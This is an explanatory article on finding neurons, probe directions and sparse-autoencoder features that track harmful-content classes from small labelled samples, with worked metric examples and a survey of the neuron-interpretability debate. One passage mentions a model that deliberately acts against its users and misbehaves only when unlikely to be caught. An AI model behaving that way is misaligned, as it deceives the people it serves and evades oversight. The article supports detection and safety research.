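# Linking internal units of neural networks to harmful content with small labelled samples

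## Units, classes and labelled samples: what is linked to what

A neural network turns an input, such as a message or a picture, into an output through a long series of simple calculations that produce thousands of intermediate numbers. Some of these numbers rise when the input belongs to a category that a safety team cares about, such as hate speech or instructions for building a weapon. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, try to establish which numbers go with which category. Safety teams can use this knowledge to build detectors that need little computing power, or to find out why an existing filter makes certain mistakes. The links are hard to establish because a team often has only a few dozen or a few hundred examples that people have labelled.

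### Layers, neurons and units

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the previous layer and computes a new list. Each position in that list is a neuron, and the number it holds for a given input is its activation. In a simple layer, the activation is a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, with negative sums set to zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. Nobody assigns meanings to neurons during training, so if a neuron's activation rises when the input contains a threat, someone has to discover that afterwards.

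*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that gives one number per input. This broad definition is useful because a single neuron is not always the right thing to study. It covers neurons, channels (each one filter applied across a whole image), directions (weighted sums of the neurons in a layer) and dictionary features. A dictionary feature is a unit learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. A unit "fires" when its activation passes a set threshold. Analysts use "cluster" for either a group of units that behave alike or a group of inputs that produce similar activations, so readers have to check which is meant.

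A language model splits a message into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation for each neuron at every token, so a message of forty tokens yields forty activations per neuron. Researchers have to choose how to reduce these to one number, and they usually take the average or the maximum.

### Two kinds of network

Some networks are trained as harmful-content classifiers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people write a policy, curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples under it, and train the network on those examples. The network never receives the policy itself, so it has to learn the rule from whatever the unsafe examples have in common. Its output is already a score for the class, so finding a unit near the output that goes with the class is unsurprising. Units further from the output are more interesting.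 One might respond to threats and another to the names of ethnic groups, regardless of how the sentence uses them, and an analyst would need new labels for those narrower categories to check.

The other case is a general language model whose output is text and whose activations feed an added classifier. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took the activations at one middle layer for every token and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on them, while leaving the language model unchanged. The simplest probe they describe is an average over the $n$ tokens of a message:

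$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$, and $w$ is a list of learned weights, one per neuron. When the score passes a threshold, the system can step in instead of continuing with the answer. Because $w$ defines a weighted sum of neurons, the probe is a direction and therefore a unit. It adds little computation because the model already computes the activations. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every message with a second model of comparable capability could double the computing cost. Google DeepMind has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

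In the language-model case, only the probe's training uses the harmful-content labels. The model's general training may already have led it to represent threats differently from recipes, which is the main reason to hope that a small sample could be enough.

### The two lists

To link a unit in any network to a class of content, an analyst runs a set of inputs through the network and records the unit's activation on each. People then label each input as positive if it falls inside the class, meaning the category defined in the labelling policy, and negative if it falls outside. This produces two lists of equal length, one of activations and one of labels. An attribution (the claim that this unit stands for this class) rests on comparing them. Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 published methods for judging what a unit stands for and showed that nearly all of them are formulas applied to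 two such lists.

Here is an invented example for the class "incites violence", with a unit that fires above 4.0:

| Message | Activation | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring bats tonight and make them bleed | 8.1 | positive | true positive |
| Police say he threatened to burn the house down | 6.9 | negative | false positive |
| Somebody should burn his house down | 6.4 | positive | true positive |
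| The film ends with a riot and a burning house | 5.0 | negative | false positive |
| Our team will murder them on Saturday | 3.7 | negative | true negative |
| She gets home at six, you know what to do | 1.2 | positive | false negative |
| The train leaves at nine | 0.3 | negative | true negative |
| Can you send me the lasagne recipe? | 0.0 | negative | true negative |

The unit fires on four messages, and two of them belong to the class, so its precision is 50%. Recall is the share of the class that the unit fires on, here two of three, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it fires on, here two of five, or 40%. Both false positives are near-miss negatives, harmless examples that resemble the class in topic, wording or form. Without the police report, the film and the football message in the sample, the unit would have seemed much more accurate than it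 is.

All three numbers depend on the threshold. At 7.5 the unit fires only on the first message, which gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 33%. At 1.0 it fires on all three positives but also on three of the five negatives. The AUC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a random positive gets a higher activation than a random negative. The positive is higher in 11 of the table's 3 × 5 = 15 pairs, so the AUC is 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

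Precision and recall also have to be read together to tell whether the class is the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. For the class "animal" its precision is perfect and its recall 50%. For "dog" the recall is perfect and the precision 67%. Only "pet" gets 100% on both. (Their paper swaps the two words, because it treats the concept as the predictor and the neuron's firing as the thing to predict.)

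Working classifiers show the same trade-off. *CoPE* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, had 88% precision and 64% recall on a hate-speech set built by the developers of a competing classifier, while Google's ShieldGemma had 68% and 98%. The two scored much closer together on a public hate-speech benchmark, where Llama Guard 3 had 87% precision and 79% recall and ShieldGemma had 82% on both measures. A classifier's precision and recall can therefore change substantially with the set of examples used to test it.

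The largest change comes from prevalence, the share of all real traffic that belongs to the class. In the toy table it is three in eight. If it were 0.05%, a million messages would contain 500 positives. The same unit would fire on about 333 of those and on about 400,000 harmless messages, so that roughly one alarm in 1,200 would be right. In general, with prevalence $p$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall}\times p}{\text{recall}\times p + \text{false positive rate}\times(1-p)}$$

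At that prevalence, even a unit with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of only about 4%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### Why labels are scarce

The 0.05% figure is realistic, since it is OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT messages that contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. Its estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania is 0.01%. A team drawing messages at random would have to read about 200,000 to find 100 positives for the first class, and a million for the second. Positives are somewhat more common in social media posts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content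 on Facebook at 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, so finding 100 positives would still require close to 50,000 items. In practice, teams search for positives instead of sampling at random, and this search introduces its own bias.

Finding a candidate is only part of the difficulty. Some classes need expert labellers, and experts disagree. When clinicians rated whether ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations were desirable, OpenAI found agreement of only 71–77%. Two labellers could easily disagree about the sixth message in the table. Some material distresses the people who have to read or watch it. The law in many countries also bars most teams from holding examples of some of this material, above all child sexual abuse imagery.

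Labels also go out of date when content policies change. Japan Today's *Threats to U.S. lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) recounts that Meta rolled back its restrictions on speech about gender and sexual identity in 2025. After such a change, a post that counted as a positive may become a negative, even though the network's activations for it stay the same. Better measurement can also change reported figures under a fixed policy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an apparent rise in adult nudity on Instagram to improved measurement rather than an actual increase in views.

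The shortage of labelled examples is most extreme when the class is misbehaviour by the AI model itself. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) consider a developer who has one to three verified cases of a model deliberately acting against its users' intent, and thousands of records of normal behaviour. Such cases could be few because training has mostly worked, or because the model misbehaves only when it is unlikely to get caught. Tyagi and Heimersheim worry about the second possibility. They had to use spam and dishonest answers as stand-ins for such cases.

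All these settings mainly lack positive examples. Harmless examples are easy to get, although good near-miss negatives take work because somebody has to find or write them and check them against the policy.

### Where the approach comes from

Matching units to labelled concepts became systematic in image recognition. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged several image collections into one with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of all image positions. They compared the regions above this threshold with the labelled regions of every concept, and counted the unit as a detector of its best match if the overlap exceeded 4% of the area the two covered together. The method needs a lot of labelling, with an average of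 491 images per object class, although the minimum was 10. It can also match units only to concepts that have been labelled. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version, show a unit that the method matched to "crosswalk" but human raters described as "horizontal lines".

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, started from a concept instead of a unit. A user collects a small set of pictures that show the concept and a set of random ones, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations at some layer. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the "concept activation vector". In one case, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough to indicate that "arms" mattered more to a network's recognition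 of dumbbells than the other concepts they tried. But the procedure returns a vector even for a random set of pictures, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarded concepts whose measured effect on the output was not consistent across the runs. Fitting a direction to a few dozen harmful messages carries the same risk of finding a meaningless direction, because a layer with thousands of neurons offers many ways to separate two small groups.

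### Three claims in one attribution

A statement such as "this is the incitement unit" can be a claim of association, prediction or use. An association claim means that the unit's activation correlates with the class in the labelled sample. A prediction claim means that this correlation will also hold on new data. A use claim means that the network relies on the unit when it handles the class, so changing the unit would change the output.

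The toy table supports a modest association. It provides little evidence about prediction, because it contains only eight messages, picked by the person who wrote them. It cannot show whether the network uses the unit. The unit might respond to violent vocabulary, which many inciting messages share with police reports, while the network's output depends on something else. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make this point with refusal, when a language model declines a request. If activations at a layer correlate with refusal, a researcher may say that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer could drive both. A claim of use requires an intervention such as ablation, in which a researcher sets a unit to zero or to its average value and observes how the output changes. Even then,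 the result holds only for the conditions tested and does not show that the unit is the only mechanism.

Interpretability researchers often treat such interventions as the gold standard. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) points out that other sciences learn a lot from correlations, as when geneticists link red hair to painkiller tolerance. This seems right for a team that only wants a detector, since it needs prediction and not evidence that the network uses the unit. The team still has to specify the new data it wants to predict on, because a detector that works on one kind of traffic can fail on another. The probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts, for example, generalised poorly to long ones.

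Evidence that a model uses a unit does not show that the unit detects harmful content well. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes dictionary features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet for unsafe code, deception and dangerous information. These features fire on those topics and influence the model's output in the expected way, but the paper adds that this does not show they are useful for safety. A feature could fire on the right topic and influence the output as expected, yet still miss half of the dangerous requests.

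## Which parts of a network can carry a harmful-content concept

Before a team can compare activations with labels, it must choose which units to record. Neurons, directions and dictionary features differ in how a team obtains them, how many it has to search and what tends to go wrong.

### Neurons, directions and dictionary features as candidates

Neurons need no preparation because the network already computes their values. In a language model, "neurons" usually means the hidden units of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Figures for Google's Gemma 3 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) imply about 37,000 neurons in the smallest model and 1.3 million in the largest. These counts matter when labels are few. A neuron unrelated to a class has a 1 in 184,756 chance of ranking ten positive examples above ten negative ones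 without a mistake, so about seven of 1.3 million such neurons would do so by luck.

A layer contains infinitely many directions, so nobody can go through a list of them. Teams usually compute one from the labelled sample instead. They can train a probe, or simply subtract the average activations of the negatives from those of the positives:

$$w = \bar{x}_{+} - \bar{x}_{-}$$

A direction $w$ gives a new message with activations $x$ the score $w \cdot x$. A direction can add up weak evidence from thousands of neurons, but it also picks up every other difference between the harmful and harmless messages in the sample. If the threats came from chat logs and the harmless messages from newspapers, $w$ will partly track chat style.

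A sparse autoencoder produces a finite list of dictionary features without any labels. A team then needs labelled examples only to choose among the features, whereas it would need them to build a direction. The list can be long. Neuronpedia's *Qwen 3 32B BatchTopK SAEs* (2026) includes a dictionary labelled "65k" for a single layer of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, and searching every layer requires a dictionary for each one.

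Much of the field moved from neurons to probes and dictionaries over the past few years. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) gives three reasons: a neuron can mix several meanings, a list of neurons comes with no stated threshold, and readings from one study did not carry over to the next. The paper also points out that researchers gave up the advantages of reading neurons directly. A direct reading requires no second trained model, and researchers can repeat it at another stage of training, or on another model of the same architecture, and compare the results. They can also remove the neurons they have identified and see what changes.

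### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several different things. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If polysemantic neurons are common, a neuron that fires on every threat in a small sample might also fire on something the sample doesn't include.

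The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents concepts as overlapping directions. If each concept had its own neuron, a network with 1,000 neurons could hold at most 1,000 concepts, which is too few for most purposes. With overlapping directions, it can hold many more.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and three concepts to store, namely threats, cooking and football. Training could place them 120 degrees apart:

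| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A threat of strength 4 produces the activations 4 and 0. Multiplying these by a concept's row and adding the results reads that concept back out, which gives 4 for threats and −2 for each of the other concepts. Setting negative values to zero correctly leaves only threats. Someone who studied neuron 2 alone would see it rise for cooking and fall for football, and would probably call it polysemantic.

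The scheme can fail when concepts occur together. A message that contains both a threat and a recipe, each at strength 4, produces activations of 2 and 3.5, and the readout gives only 2 for each concept. A detector with a threshold of 3 would miss the threat. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar error in a layout with five concepts on two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together could look like "apple". Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. It also works better in large layers, because thousands of neurons have room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles and barely interfere with each other.

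Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, rests on two assumptions. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting these directions overlap. If both hold, the right units to look for are directions, and the problem is to find them without knowing in advance what they stand for.

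### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder tries to solve this problem by learning to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Its training data are activations, which a team collects by running large amounts of ordinary text through the network. For each token, the autoencoder first turns the layer's activations $x$ into a longer list $f$, with one entry per feature:

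$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W x + b)$$

$W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the original activations from the features. Each feature $i$ has its own direction $d_i$, and the rebuilt version is

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $c$ is a learned constant. Training adjusts all of these values to make the following quantity small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

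The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the input. The second penalises active features, so training favours representing each token with few of them, and a larger $\lambda$ reduces their number further. BatchTopK, the variant used in the Qwen3-32B dictionary, has no such penalty. It keeps only the largest feature activations in each batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero.

In the two-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would learn three features whose directions match the three rows of the table. A message about cooking would then activate one feature, although it changes both neurons. The autoencoder does not label its features, so someone has to read the passages that activate a feature most strongly, propose a description and check it against passages not used to write it. For a safety class, a small labelled sample can narrow tens of thousands of features to a shortlist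 worth examining this way.

There is evidence that sparse autoencoders can separate concepts that a single neuron mixes. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network with a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Earlier researchers had found neurons in those layers that detect curves at various angles, but some angles were missing. The autoencoders found detectors for some of the missing angles and split some polysemantic neurons into clearer features. Curves are simple and appear in nearly every picture, however, so this result may not extend to hate speech, which is more complex and less common.

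An autoencoder may have no feature for a rare class because it is trained to reconstruct all activations. A class that makes up 0.05% of the training text accounts for roughly 0.05% of the reconstruction error, so leaving out a feature for it adds little to the total error. The autoencoder may also split the class across several features, such as one for threats in English and another for threats in song lyrics. Each feature would then have high precision for the class but low recall. A larger dictionary makes both a dedicated feature and splitting more likely.

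The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the training run. Two autoencoders that start from different random weights can learn partly different dictionaries from the same activations, so an attribution such as "feature 41,207 stands for incitement" applies only to one dictionary. A team that retrains its autoencoder has to repeat the attribution. Researchers have also obtained plausible-looking features from networks with random weights, which is a reason to test whether the network uses a feature.

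### The dispute over readable neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for moving away from studying neurons. Cammarata, who works at the American AI company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now thinks the neuron detects the V shape shared by a cat's pointed face and the front of a car. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its response. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

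Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern during training and then learns to detect related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily mistake these patterns for an arbitrary mixture.

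The two accounts make different predictions about small networks. If superposition is right, smaller networks should combine more unrelated concepts in each neuron. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones instead had coarser neurons, such as one car neuron covering many kinds of car. The original network had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. With architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, he counts 99–100% of them as easy to interpret. This is fairly strong evidence that poor architecture caused much of the difficulty in interpreting that network's neurons. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to cover far more topics.

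For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately, as two "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

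The newsletter thezvi warned that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses two figures from the same network. The Hindustan Times reports that the 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons, and that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them. The random error for a sample of that size is about plus or minus four percentage points. The definition of "one main meaning" could change the estimate much more, and Cammarata notes that the Qwen3-32B numbers depend on the chosen thresholds.

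IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to the Hindustan Times, he also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous only when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and inspecting each neuron on its own would not reveal this.

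Both objections matter in practice for harmful content. A neuron that responds only to "people getting hurt" would count as readable, but it would fire on threats, police reports and film reviews alike. Completeness matters because most traffic is harmless. If 0.05% of messages are harmful, an overlooked secondary function that makes a neuron fire on 0.5% of harmless messages would produce about ten false alarms for every harmful message. An audit that sorts neurons by their main function could easily miss such a small secondary one.

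In Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which followed in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks called experts. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or one dominant mode, though some were polysemantic. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which contains few near-misses, so this figure is little evidence that the descriptions can distinguish a threat from a report of a threat.

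Other work supports parts of the case for neurons. Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis as dictionary features, meaning that researchers can trace what a model does on a task through about as few neurons as dictionary features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can still fire in unrelated contexts, since it may contribute only one concept in each.

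The unreviewed follow-up study by inneratom-ai is less encouraging. Tigges and colleagues could set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on each token while raising the model's prediction error by 2.9%. The follow-up applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share kept under their rule rises from 7.8% to about 18% when the count includes a shared block that they had left untouched. A person may be able to read each neuron, but a model still uses far too many on any one token for a person to read them all.

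These results make neurons worth including in the search for a team with a small labelled sample, but they do not show that a neuron exists for the team's class. Shone and Dunlap (2026) ran a more direct test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons without labels, using the passages that activate each neuron, its description and its effect on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

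### Strong, weak and negative activations

What a neuron appears to represent can depend on the activation threshold used to interpret it. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people related to him, and a *Titanic* neuron that also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Descriptions of the neurons are also most accurate in those ranges. A description based on a neuron's strongest examples may therefore be accurate for those examples but wrong for most inputs with activations above zero.

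With harmful content, strong activations might come from explicit threats and weaker ones from arguments, crime news and sport. A low threshold would then gain some recall but also flag the near-misses a detector should avoid. The method of combining a message's token activations into one number also matters. A 40-token message with an activation of 8 on one token and 0.2 on the others has an average of about 0.4, the same as a message with 0.4 on every token. The maximum distinguishes the two because only the first contains a strong activation.

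Recording only each neuron's highest activation misses any concept the neuron carries through negative activations. A neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running state, so a negative activation adds the reverse of that list. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that adds the name "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron does this only through negative activations, and an automated description of when it activates did not mention John. Recording each neuron's lowest activation as well avoids this problem but doubles the number of candidates.

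### Whether "harmful" is one concept

A labelling policy may put weapons instructions, fraud and racial abuse into one class because the same response applies to all of them, but there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on general text to represent them alike. If all three shifted a layer's activations in the same direction, that direction would be enough to detect them. Otherwise, a single direction would detect some of them less well than separate directions would.

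Suppose a class has $k$ equally strong subconcepts whose directions are all at right angles. A single direction that averages them captures only $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the strength of each, which is 71% for two subconcepts and 45% for five. A strong example of one subconcept then gets a modest score, and a harmless message that slightly resembles several of them can score higher. Separate directions with separate thresholds avoid this, but each needs its own positive examples, and 50 examples spread over five subconcepts leave ten for each.

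Cammarata expects many broad safety concepts to split into smaller parts. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he calls "deception" a useful first frame but thinks the building blocks of deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure, which researchers can learn only by looking inside the model. Some concepts may not fit a set of straight directions. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects examples of activations that form curves, such as loops for the days of the week and the months of the year. A score along one direction cannot track position around a loop, because it rises along one side and falls along the other. These examples don't show whether any class of harmful content has such a shape.

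A team can investigate its own class by computing a direction for each subconcept and measuring the angles between them, but small samples distort the result. Each estimated direction contains random error, and in a layer with thousands of neurons the errors of two estimates are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two subconcepts with identical true directions can therefore look unrelated. To account for this, the team can split the examples of one subconcept in half, compute a direction from each half and use the similarity between the two as a baseline. If two halves of the fraud examples have a cosine similarity of 0.3 (on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), a similarity of 0.28 between fraud and threat samples of the same size as those halves is no evidence that the network represents fraud and threats differently.

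## Scoring how well a unit matches a class

To choose among candidate units, a team needs a score that compares each unit's activations with the labels. Researchers use many such scores, which can rank the same units very differently. The rankings differ mostly when the class is rare, as harmful content usually is.

### The scores and their formulas

A firing threshold sorts the labelled inputs into true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). The incitement unit in the toy table has a threshold of 4.0, which gives two true positives, two false positives, one false negative and three true negatives. The last column below gives its scores.

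| Score | Formula | Reading | Toy unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | $\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$ | Share of firings that belong to the class | 0.50 |
| Recall | $\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$ | Share of the class on which the unit fires | 0.67 |
| F1 | $\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$ | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, low if either is low | 0.57 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | $\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$ | Overlap of firings and class, as a share of everything in either | 0.40 |
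| AUC | $\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i\in +}\sum_{j\in -}\mathbf{1}(a_i>a_j)$ | Chance that a random positive gets a higher activation than a random negative | 0.73 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | $\sum_k (R_k-R_{k-1})\,P_k$ | Average precision as the threshold falls and recall rises | 0.72 |
| Mean activation difference | $\bar a_+-\bar a_-$ | How much higher the unit's activation is on positives | 2.05 |
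| Pearson correlation | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_y}$ | How closely activations follow the labels in a straight line | 0.34 |

$a_i$ is the activation on input $i$, and $y_i$ is its label, 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. There are $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives. A bar marks an average, and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average. $P_k$ and $R_k$ are precision and recall at the $k$-th threshold, counting from the highest. A tie counts as half in the AUC.

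Only the first four scores need a firing threshold. F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so F1 and IoU always rank units in the same order and there is no reason to compute both.

Lowering the threshold one message at a time shows how the AUPRC is calculated. The toy unit's three positives have the highest, third-highest and sixth-highest activations, so precision is 1/1 when the threshold reaches the first, 2/3 at the second and 3/6 at the third. The AUPRC is the average of these, 0.72. A unit with random activations gets an AUPRC close to the share of positives in the sample, here 0.375, but an AUC of about 0.5 whatever that share is.

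With yes-or-no labels, Pearson correlation is a rescaled mean difference:

$$r = \frac{\bar a_+-\bar a_-}{\sigma_a}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of positives in the sample. For the toy unit this is 2.05/2.95 × 0.48, or 0.34. Because $q$ appears in the formula, a correlation from a balanced sample is not comparable with one from ordinary traffic.

### Setting the threshold

Researchers often choose a threshold that makes a unit fire on a fixed share of inputs, as Network Dissection did. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the top 5% of inputs in their simulations. Oikarinen and colleagues tried different shares on a small set of units and kept whichever worked best for each score.

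Setting a unit to fire on a fixed share of inputs works badly if that share is much larger than the class. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, the class covers 0.1% of inputs and the unit fires on 5%, so even a unit that fired on every input in the class would have a precision of only 2%. The simulated unit fires on 90% of the class and has a precision of 1.8%. Its accuracy, the share of inputs on which firing and label agree, is 95%, which is lower than the 99.9% accuracy of a unit that never fires.

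Small labelled samples also make it hard to set a threshold, because they usually contain a much higher share of positives than real traffic, and the top 5% of 100 labelled messages is just five messages. A team can instead set the threshold on unlabelled traffic, for example at the activation that only 0.1% of ordinary messages exceed. This also fixes the approximate number of alarms in advance.

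Alternatively, a team can choose the threshold that gives a target recall on its labelled positives, but recall may differ on new data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector, with its threshold set for 80% recall, reached only 68% on the test data.

Every threshold also discards information about how strongly a unit activates. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and prediction error. On average, the 2% of images with the highest activations accounted for only about 10% of a neuron's total effect, while the top half accounted for 77%. One neuron activated most strongly on snow and skiing and less strongly on dog-like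 animals, so a high threshold would hide its response to the animals.

By contrast, Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence in a recent language model occurs at its extreme activations. The difference may come from the type of network, and they also counted strongly negative activations. In any case, a working detector needs a threshold to decide whether to act on a message, but a comparison between units doesn't require one.

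### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Precision and recall each fail to notice one kind of mismatch, as the earlier example of the pets neuron showed. IoU notices both:

| Candidate label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Labels for harmful content can mislead in the same way. For a unit that fires on threats, the label "mentions violence" would get perfect precision if every threat mentions violence, and "threatens a politician" would get perfect recall.

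Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names of precision and recall, and they also use two versions of AUC. Their "AUC" measures how well the label predicts whether the unit fires. Their "inverse AUC", the version in the formula table, measures how well the unit's activation predicts the label, which is the relevant measure for a team that wants to detect a class. All results quoted below from their paper treat the unit as a detector of the class.

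### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into a general test for scores. They take a unit with its correct labels and damage the labels in two ways, either of which should lower a useful score. In the missing labels test, they delete each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a class that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they mark random negatives as positive until the number of positives doubles, which imitates a class that is too broad.

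They ran the tests on real units in eight settings, including image classifiers, language models and a probe, and on simulated units that matched a class perfectly. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every version of the tests. This is a low bar, and they present passing as necessary but not sufficient.

Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Cosine similarity is like correlation, but without first subtracting the averages. Accuracy failed both tests. Precision failed the extra labels test and recall failed the missing labels test, as expected from the pets example. AUC and mean activation difference also failed the missing labels test. On real units, deleting half the labels noticeably lowered the AUC only 53% of the time and the mean difference only 60% of the time.

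Two of the five metrics that passed have caveats. AUPRC passed fully only in the version that treats the label as the prediction. The detector's version passed on real units but failed in simulation when the class covered half of all inputs, so Oikarinen and colleagues rate it as borderline. Cosine similarity is sensitive to a constant shift in activations. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of units, which doesn't change what the units respond to, its score for finding the right labels fell from 0.90 to 0.04, where 1 is perfect. Correlation was unaffected, so there is little reason to use cosine similarity instead.

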